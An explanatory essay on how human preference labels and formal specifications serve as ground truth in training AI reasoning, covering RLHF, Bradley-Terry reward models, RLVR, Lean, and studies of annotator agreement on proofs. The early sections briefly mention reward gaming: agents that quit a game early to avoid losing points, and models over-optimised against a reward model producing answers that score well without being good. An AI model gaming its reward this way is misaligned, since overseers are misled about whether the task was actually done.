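# Human judgement and formal specification as standards of correctness for AI reasoning

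## How human judgement came to define correct answers in AI training

In machine learning, ground truth is the standard developers use to judge answers right or wrong when they train or test a system. It can be a known number for a sum in arithmetic, but for many other tasks it is people's opinions. Developers show outputs to annotators, who may be crowd workers or experts, and each annotator records a verdict, called a label, such as "correct", "step 3 is wrong" or "A is better than B". The system then learns to produce outputs that earn good labels.

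Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came to rely on human judgements through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns to predict which outputs people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce them. Researchers devised the method for goals that nobody could write down, where success depends mostly on what people prefer. Developers later applied it to mathematics, computer code and plans, where an output can be wrong even if people prefer it. For example, a proof may have a gap that its readers don't notice.

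### Tasks without a reward function

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts) tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that turns events into rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write it. A rough substitute is risky because the agent may maximise its reward without doing the job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

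Demonstrations do not always help either, because people cannot easily show a robot how to move a body that has many joints and is unlike their own. They can often recognise the right movement when they see it, though, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on that ability. Having a person rate everything the agent did would have taken too much time, since such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So they asked for judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, fitted a model to those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward.

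Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, and the name RLHF came later. Their survey covers only methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". If annotators consistently prefer one behaviour to another, these methods have no other standard by which that preference could be wrong.

### How RLHF works

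For language models, the process starts after the model has learned from example dialogues to answer questions instead of merely continuing text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still updates, describes the steps that follow.

Developers first collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Many labelling interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to a choice between A and B before training.

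They then fit a reward model, a model that learns from human labels to predict how people would rate an output. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small addition that makes it return a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

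Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or a predicted 73% chance that an annotator will choose A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, and the larger penalty changes the scores more.

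Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and no point on it separates right answers from wrong ones. If an annotator compares two faulty proofs and picks the more convincing one, the reward model learns to score that proof higher, because the formula has no term for whether either proof is correct.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty. This penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those it started with, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human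 preference, and too much optimisation against it can produce answers that score well but aren't good.

Christiano and colleagues ran their version on simulated robots and Atari games, with all the steps running at the same time. Annotators compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, some agents learned only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies.

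Most of these tasks had a reward function that the researchers hid from the agent, so they could compare training on human labels with training on the true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons produced results close to those from the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. For these, the researchers also collected labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer program labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates caused the shortfall. They also allowed for error in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip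 never rises above 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

Human labels were sometimes a better signal than a game's own score. In the driving game Enduro, annotators rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent learned more from that than a standard algorithm did from the score. The example that best fits the method's purpose is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of clips, which took less than an hour of human time. No reward function for a backflip existed, so the researchers' opinion of the clips was the only standard available.

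### From tone to mathematics

OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. Work on summaries followed, and then in 2022 InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions and whose approach the field went on to adopt. Lambert reports that its developers used roughly ten thousand example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes in how OpenAI collected the data. According to Lambert, preference training largely contributes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

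But people ask chat assistants all sorts of questions, and one reward model may have to grade all the answers. Lambert gives a simple example of a rating scale whose top mark means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and whose bottom mark means "incorrect or unhelpful". The scale combines whether the answer is true and whether the reader found it useful into one number, so a model trained on that number cannot distinguish which of the two an annotator was judging.

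Laboratories also bought judgements on reasoning specifically. Lambert reports that demand for mathematics and coding annotators has been so high that buyers must book them weeks ahead. A smaller contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks, and the early batches are often wasted while the buyer and supplier agree on what counts as a good label.

For mathematics, researchers also made the labels finer. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, and it is trained on steps labelled correct, neutral or incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper from which Lambert takes the method, human annotators supplied the labels. An outcome reward model returns the same sort of score but predicts only whether the final answer is right, so developers can take its training labels from an answer key instead of relying on human judgement.

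*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies human judgement to plans for repairing the damage when something goes wrong while an AI system is operating a computer on a user's behalf. People compare pairs of plans against a list of criteria, and a reward model learns from their choices. This is reasonable because people weigh the criteria differently from one situation to the next, and anyone writing fixed instructions for a grading model would have to guess the weights. But some of what people judge doesn't depend on weights. For example, a plan may be unable to restore a deleted file however sensible it looks. A label that records only that plan A is better doesn't separate the two kinds of judgement.

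### Standards that a program can apply

When a task has a correct answer, developers can sometimes check a model's output directly instead of asking an annotator to judge it. The simplest way is to check it against a verified reference, which may be a known answer, a known solution, or a suite of tests that a program must pass. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the result of such a check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, contrast it with RLHF because the reward comes from a rule-based verifier that compares each output with a reference, not from a model of human preference. The rest of the training method can stay the same, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes RLVR as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*,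 a practitioner's account of small-scale training runs, describes preference tuning as teaching taste with a learned judge and RLVR as teaching judgement with a program as the judge.

A team that included Lambert coined the method's name in late 2024 for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made the method famous with its reasoning model R1. R1's developers used test cases from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, for programming questions, and they assembled mathematics problems whose results a program could check. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a reward model is no longer necessary for teaching a model to solve many hard problems in mathematics, science and coding.

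A formal specification goes further than an answer key. It states a requirement in a language with exact rules of meaning, so a program called a checker can test whether an output meets it, even an output nobody has seen before. The proof assistant Lean, for example, checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Other checkers test whether a plan reaches its goal under stated rules. Writing the requirement still takes human judgement, and *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) states a limit that applies to automatic rewards in general. Such a reward is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent", where the predicates are the conditions the program actually tests.

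### The mix of training signals in 2026

Laboratories now sort training tasks largely by how easily a program can check them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its fourth generation of models, distinguishes easy-to-verify tasks, for which simple rules or test cases are enough, from hard-to-verify tasks, which have traditionally needed RLHF and a great deal of human annotation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) lists mathematics, logic puzzles, code generation and formalisation (translating ordinary statements or proofs into a formal language) as domains where RLVR has brought large gains. It counts diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI alignment research among the "fuzzy" tasks that resist RLVR.

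The balance between the two has shifted quickly. Tülu 3's developers used about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale RLVR until its results levelled off, then added preference reward models in the final stage, alongside more checkable problems. It added them because an earlier version, R1-Zero, trained only on rule-based rewards, had poor language skills and mixed languages in its answers. An answer check rewards a correct solution equally whether it is clear or unpleasant to read, so developers still use preferences to reward clarity.

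People now give fewer of the verdicts directly on tasks that no program can check. One common replacement is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges an answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judging model. DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model from V4's training. The model that writes the answers also grades them, using rubrics and a small, varied set of human annotations. Ye and Benton studied whether a developer could use fewer expert verdicts by fitting a proxy to them and refreshing it as training went on. In their test on alignment research plans, this matched the results of direct expert grading with a tenth of the expert's verdicts. The "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person,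 so the reduction in human labour is an extrapolation.

Human preference data are still valuable. Lambert finds that academic studies get comparable results from model-generated preferences, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Annotators also now spend more of their time writing prompts and working on problems at the edge of what models can do. Outsiders cannot tell how much each large developer relies on annotators, because the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their full training recipes.

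Mathematics has not moved entirely to automatic checks either. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) criticises rule-based verifiers as inflexible and trains a language model to grade answers by reasoning about them. The problem is most acute for proofs in ordinary prose, because an answer key can confirm the final line but not the argument. When DeepSeek tests V4 on formal mathematics, the model uses Lean and can make up to 500 tool calls while attempting a proof. In a more compute-intensive variant, it first drafts solutions in natural language, filters them by its own verification, and passes the remaining drafts to a formal agent as guidance. Until Lean accepts a proof, the assessment of those drafts is still a matter of judgement, made by a model instead of a human annotator.

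## The difference between being correct and being judged correct

A verdict on a proof can be wrong, whether it comes from a person or a model, because the proof either establishes its claim or fails to. The case against using human labels as ground truth for proofs, programs and plans starts from this gap between the fact and the verdict. Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, give a short version of the case. They describe RLHF as expensive and error-prone, and they warn that its reward model may be unsound, so it may approve wrong outputs. In full, the argument has six premises:

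1. A proof, program or plan is correct or incorrect whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. A label records one person's judgement, which that person made with limited time and skill.
3. On complex logical tasks, people's judgements often depart from the facts, and not only at random.
4. A model trained on labels learns the judgements, including the mistaken ones.
5. Where someone can write the requirement in a formal language, a checker can decide whether an output conforms to it without making those mistakes.
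6. The formal requirement expresses what people wanted.

If all six hold for a task, developers should use the checker's result as ground truth instead of human labels. This conclusion doesn't extend to tasks whose requirement nobody can write formally.

### Which premises need evidence

Premise 1 is about what it means for work to be correct, so the objections to it are mostly philosophical. The claims about people in premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can give annotators work whose correctness is known, count their mistakes and check whether those mistakes tend in one direction. They can also measure how often annotators agree about reasoning, although two people can agree and both be wrong.

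The words "not only at random" are important in premise 3. Suppose three annotators each judge a proof correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is then right about 90% of the time, and adding more annotators makes it more accurate. Such errors are noise, which a developer can reduce by buying more labels. But if all three annotators overlook the same gap because the proof reads well, the error is a bias, and the majority vote misses the gap too.

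Premise 4, about what a model learns, is also empirical. Training on many labels may average out scattered mistakes, much as a vote does, so the premise is most likely to hold for mistakes that annotators share.

Premise 5 is partly true by definition. A checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, but whether a particular checker is sound depends on its code. A program must also be able to decide whether the specification is met. Jha and colleagues limit their method to tasks whose final output is in a formal language and for which a tool can check the output piece by piece. In one task, a model translated pseudo-code, an informal description of a program's steps, into C++. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the two are equivalent, so the researchers counted the code as correct if it passed every test case, which is a weaker requirement.

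Somebody has to establish premise 6 separately for each specification, by comparing the formal text with what people meant.

### The answer and the argument

Premise 1 is ambiguous unless we specify what is supposed to be correct. Suppose a model claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, and offers a proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factoring is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the polynomial is 1, but the model's product is (−1)(1)², or −1.

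With the right factoring, the proof takes one line. A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, so their product isn't negative. The claim is true, but the model's proof doesn't establish it. That proof would fail even if its factoring were right, because (x − 1)(x + 1)² is negative for every x strictly between −1 and 1.

The mistake is also easy to miss. The two products have the same factors, but the exponent is on a different one, and both products equal 0 at x = 1 and x = −1. An annotator who tests only those two values will see no difference, though any other value would reveal it.

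Suppose a model gives a bad proof of a true claim, and one annotator labels the work "correct" while another labels it "incorrect". Neither has necessarily made a mistake, since one may have graded the claim and the other the proof. Grading against an answer key that lists the claim as true would reward the model despite its bad proof.

A grading scale can reduce the ambiguity. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 7 for AI solutions to research-level mathematics. A proof scores 5 or 6 only if it is valid overall and reaches the right conclusion. A proof with logical errors that make it invalid scores at most 4, as the cubic proof should. But the scale also allows small calculation mistakes at 5 or 6 if they don't undermine correctness, and a hurried grader might put a misplaced exponent in that category. The grader has to notice that the exponent changes the sign of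 the product to see that it undermines the proof.

Correctness also depends on a stated requirement. A program is correct with respect to a specification, which defines what output it should produce for each input. Computer scientists call a program partially correct if every answer it returns is right, and totally correct if it also always returns one. A program that runs forever is partially correct, because it never gives a wrong answer. Similarly, a plan is correct relative to a goal and to assumptions about what each action does. Premise 1 is therefore most defensible in a narrower form, that opinion doesn't change whether an object meets a requirement once both are fixed.

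### Experts who accepted faulty proofs

Mathematicians have sometimes accepted an argument for years before anyone found the flaw. De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, calls an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts a "simil-proof", whether or not it is a proof. In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for what is now called Dehn's lemma, a result in topology, and other mathematicians used it to prove further results. Hellmuth Kneser found a significant gap in the argument in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos finally proved the lemma in 1957. Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for 11 years before it was shown to be wrong.

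Both claims were true, as in the cubic example, so the label "correct" would have fit each claim but not the argument for it. De Toffoli thinks Dehn was plausibly justified in believing he had a proof, since he had been careful and his peers had accepted his argument. She rejects the idea that a proof is whatever convinces people, because someone can have good reasons for a verdict and still be wrong.

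A verdict can also be right even if the judge has found no error. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes submitting a claimed proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A magic square is a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. The journal's reviewer declined to look for a mistake, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean.

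Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never used Lean, formalised his manuscript in it with AI coding agents. To formalise the last step, he had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over. He had relied on certain polynomials not being squares of other polynomials, but he needed them never to take square values. These conditions differ because a polynomial such as t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, a square number. He verified in Lean that his theorem follows if the missing claim holds, so the theorem may still be true.

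The reviewer was right that the proof was unlikely to work, but Fukui calls that judgement a forecast because the reviewer based it on the record of earlier attempts. A label doesn't show whether it came from a forecast or from checking the proof. A model trained on many forecasts like this could learn what failed papers tend to look like without learning to find a gap in a proof.

### Tasks with no fact beyond preference

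One objection to premise 1 is that for much of what people ask of AI systems, there is no fact that a judgement could get wrong. Lambert presents two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks how anyone would decide which is better. If a reader prefers the first, no fact about the poems could show that the reader is mistaken. The same may be true of tone, and of helpfulness where readers want different things.

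Disagreement on such tasks can help show what different people want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators compared or rated each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where people had only slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and recorded their causes, often more than one per case. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth of the samples from each dataset, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24% respectively.

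When annotators disagree, developers usually take a majority vote and treat the minority as noise. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. Training on every individual label didn't fix this. They had more success with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, where a wide spread represents disagreement.

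These results do not apply directly to proofs, because the datasets consist mostly of open-ended requests from real users. But some of the disagreements were not about taste. One request asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, and one of the answers proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator may like how that answer is written, but anyone who prefers it because they think the algorithm works is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors can be hard to detect, and that people may weigh them differently once they see them.

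Proofs leave room for legitimate disagreement too. Two annotators may disagree about how much explanation a proof needs, or how many marks to deduct for a misplaced exponent they both noticed. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes 37% of a sample of low-agreement labels on chatbot answers to differences over the seriousness of a fault. An unclear question can also have more than one right answer. The answer to "Is every natural number positive?" depends on whether 0 counts as a natural number, so two annotators who assume different definitions can both be right. If they still disagree once the definition is settled, their disagreement is not a matter of preference.

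Developers can't tell from the labels alone which situation they are in. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are observable matters, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, where disagreement is noise. At the other are tasks such as identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own beliefs and researchers should preserve the disagreement. Judging whether a long proof is valid doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The question has a single right answer, as the count does, but the answer isn't directly observable, so annotators could be as divided about a proof as about political speech.

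Agreement among annotators isn't a reliable guide to correctness either. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the researchers' rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

### Labels with no stable opinion behind them

A label may also not reflect a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from cues in the wording. ICML lists the paper as *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*.

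The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same dangerous request about a nuclear reactor. In one dataset, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 of these to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming an opinion as they answered.

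In a second dataset, which recorded how harmful people considered various prompts, the inconsistent annotators were also more permissive. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The verdict can therefore depend on whose labels the developer keeps, though harm ratings have no answer key to show which majority was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

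They also accept that labels probably reflect stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Annotators judging a step in a proof also have the advantage of a well-defined question. But an annotator who can't follow the proof still has to enter a label, and may go by the proof's length or confident tone. If that happens often, it undermines premise 2, because the label no longer records a judgement of the proof. It doesn't affect premise 1, since the proof is valid or invalid regardless of the label, and it strengthens the case against relying on labels. However, nobody in this study rated proofs, so it doesn't show how often this happens on logical tasks.

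The labelling interface can cause a similar problem. Yeh and colleagues examined a widely used dataset of paired chatbot answers and found pairs in which both answers contained misinformation or irrelevant suggestions. Annotators could not record that both were bad, so they had to choose arbitrarily or on some minor detail. They would have to do the same with two faulty proofs.

### Standards of proof as human conventions

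The objection most relevant to logical tasks is that people also invented the rules of proof. Mathematicians start from axioms, statements they accept without proof, and they could have chosen others. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Mathematicians may add either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom, so a step that relies on the hypothesis can be justified in one system but not in another.

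Granville reports that research mathematicians have little trouble with this, and that they broadly agree on a standard set of axioms. Where the choice of axioms is in doubt, De Toffoli suggests treating results as conditional on them. With that qualification, premise 1 still holds. The rules of chess are a human convention too, but an illegal move is still illegal if both players miss it. The choice between these systems doesn't affect the cubic, because the polynomial equals 1 at x = 0 in all of them.

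Another version of the objection concerns how mathematicians accept proofs. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes a 1979 paper in which Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof increases confidence in a statement only after the mathematical community has examined it. The community could gain that confidence and still have missed a flaw. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he thought people were usually poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at detecting possible weaknesses in proofs, and that the community's social standard was more reliable than formal documents. He was comparing ways of finding out whether a proof works, and each of them can give the wrong answer.

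Two recent cases show how much a proof's acceptance can differ from its correctness. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, appeared in 2021 in his own institute's journal, where a special committee handled the decision. Two other mathematicians had already reported a gap they thought no small repair could fix, and Fukui notes that the wider community has not accepted the proof. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, which he wrote with the AI model Claude. Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library had certified it, before anyone had written a complete account for human readers.

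Some philosophers doubt that formal correctness is the right thing to care about. On what they call the standard view, an ordinary proof is rigorous if mathematicians could in principle turn it into a formal one. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) defends this view against several criticisms, but concludes that it also requires a particular account of how mathematicians judge rigour, which evidence about their actual judgements could contradict. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) deny that formal correctness gives a proof its value. They argue that formal systems match good mathematical reasoning because logicians designed them to, and that mathematicians would drop a system that excluded fruitful mathematics. Mathematicians also don't have to use any single system. Gerhard Gentzen, for example,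 needed an assumption beyond the usual axioms of arithmetic to prove those axioms consistent.

Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that a formally correct proof may be worth little if it is uninteresting or nobody can understand it, and that a flawed proof can introduce techniques that are valuable elsewhere. This is a good reason to judge a proof's quality by more than a checker's approval, and developers may still want human labels for clarity or interest. It is a weaker reason to use human labels to decide whether a proof is valid. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that mathematicians can generally make a sound informal proof formally correct, and they don't expect to find a widely accepted, error-free proof that no formal system could express.

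## How far annotators agree about reasoning

If developers use human labels to determine whether a proof is valid, two competent annotators who read the same proof should usually give it the same label. Otherwise the ground truth depends on which annotator the developer asked. Researchers have measured agreement on school word problems, olympiad proofs, graduate exercises and students' homework. Annotators agree almost perfectly when they only compare a short answer with an answer key. They agree less when they must follow an argument, and much less when they must identify the first error in a solution to a hard problem.

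### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each approve 90% of solutions at random would agree on 82% of them, because both approve 81% and both reject 1%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

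κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Researchers use each annotator's overall approval rate to calculate p_e, which is how often the two would agree if neither considered the item. Kappa is 0 for the two annotators who read nothing and 1 for perfect agreement.

The two measures can differ widely. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared ways of training models on grade-school mathematics. To find out how often a right answer came from bad reasoning, two annotators checked the steps of 200 correctly answered problems for each model. One model reached the right answer, 12, for the number of face masks a man uses in two days through the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

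The annotators agreed on 87% of full solutions, yet kappa was only 0.34. Rearranging the formula gives a chance agreement of about 80%, which is what we would expect if each annotator approved about 89% of the solutions. For 200 solutions, that corresponds to roughly this pattern:

| | Second annotator approves | Second annotator finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator approves** | 165 | 13 |
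| **First annotator finds an error** | 13 | 9 |

The annotators match on 174 solutions, or 87%, but nearly all the matches are approvals. Each annotator finds an error in 22 solutions, and the other confirms only 9 of them. When errors are rare, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the annotators were careless. But a developer who wants a model to learn to recognize bad steps depends on those rare error labels.

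The disagreement also affected the researchers' estimates of how often their models reason badly. For their best model, the average annotator found faulty reasoning behind 3.4% of the right answers. The figure rises to 6.8% if one annotator's objection is enough, and falls to 0.0% if both must object. For a model trained only on final answers, the same two rules give 31.7% and 7.9%. The second model is worse under either rule, but these labels don't establish how often either model reasons badly.

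Annotators agreed far more on another task in the same study, which was to mark the first major mistake in solutions collected as training data. They agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the solutions themselves, since those with a wrong final answer often contain one clear mistake, while errors behind a right answer can be subtle. Kappa was also higher because chance agreement was only about 6%, as the first mistake could be in any of several steps.

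The researchers also selected their annotators with a qualifying test, which only 21 of 91 candidates passed, and then removed the labels of four who agreed with others less than 75% of the time. They measured the final agreement on the same problems they had used for this filtering, which they acknowledge raises the figure slightly.

Both measures describe reliability, meaning whether a second annotator would give the same label. Neither measures accuracy, but disagreement puts a lower limit on the error rate, because if two annotators apply the same standard and give opposite verdicts on a solution, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 13% of solutions, their average error rate is at least 6.5%. Agreement sets no upper limit, since they could both be wrong about every solution they agree on.

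### Doctoral-level annotators on competition problems

Models now attempt problems harder than grade-school ones. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition and olympiad problems, written by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had passed an examination and a tutorial, marked the earliest error in each solution or recorded that there was none. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misused concept, or if it left out a necessary justification.

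Even these annotators worked more slowly and gave worse labels when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions but still told them to check the model's work step by step. Three annotators labelled each of the model's solutions. If they didn't all agree, the researchers added a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth until three had given the same label. They discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, which were about 30% of the total.

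The table gives the results for the solutions that remained. Its last column covers only solutions with the right final answer.

| Problem set | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three annotators agreed, correct solutions | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
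| Omni-MATH (olympiad, hardest) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 92% on grade-school mistakes, because unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two. But when three annotators are not unanimous, at most one of the three pairs can match, so pairs of annotators agreed at most 65% of the time on flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

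Annotators agree less about flawed solutions than about correct ones partly because of the labels available. They have only one label for a solution with no error, but they can place an error at any step. Two annotators who both see that a solution fails may still disagree about whether the trouble began in step 3 or step 4. That disagreement matters to a developer who is training a process reward model, though not to someone who only wants a verdict on the whole solution.

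Agreement is lower than the table shows once the discarded solutions are counted. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. If annotators never reached agreement on three in ten of the original solutions, the first three agreed on roughly 46% of all the solutions they read.

The last column shows that, on the hardest set, more than half of the solutions with the right final answer contained a step that the annotators considered wrong. Grading by final answer alone would have marked all of them correct. The true share may be higher, because annotators disagreed more about flawed solutions and the researchers therefore probably discarded more of them. However, the models date from 2024, and some later ones did much better. When human judges in a 2025 study also required a valid proof, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer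 accuracy, though OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

### Experts grading whole proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked judges to label model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, a simpler task than locating an error. The thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, labelled 5,062 proofs. They had official solutions where these existed, and written rules about which omissions a correct proof could contain. They could decline to grade a proof that was beyond their expertise or too convoluted. About 10% of the proofs were each graded by two judges, who agreed in 90.4% of cases.

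This is much stronger agreement than the 87% on school problems, although the percentage is only slightly higher. About 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct. If the double-graded proofs had the same mix, chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was about 0.80.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. They assume that the judges err independently with the same probability p, so that two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

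0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This is close to the most favourable reading possible. Disagreement on 9.6% of proofs implies an average error rate of at least 4.8%, and assuming that judges err independently barely raises the estimate above that minimum. If some flaws tend to escape every judge, the true rate is higher, and the double grading cannot reveal it.

The study also uses this figure as the human baseline for judging proofs. GPT-5 scored 89.3% on a single attempt and 90.8% by majority vote over five, which the researchers describe as human-level. But the human labels were the answer key for that test. If 5% of them are wrong, a judge that never made a mistake would score about 95%. GPT-5's score is therefore a measure of reliability, showing that it agreed with a human judge about as often as another human did.

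Competition graders usually give marks instead of a verdict. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset of 435 proofs that experts marked from 0 to 7. Each problem had its own marking scheme listing the steps that earned points and the faults that lost them. Before the main grading, two experts graded 108 solutions separately and discussed their differences until they had a common protocol. More than one expert then graded 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

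Agreement within one point is a lenient test. Two people choosing marks from 0 to 7 at random would pass it 34% of the time. A 6 and a 7 also count as agreement, although only a 7 means fully correct. The experts could also consult a judgement written by an AI system, and shared advice can bring marks closer together whether or not it is right. Still, a rate of 87.5% is far above chance, and serious disputes were uncommon.

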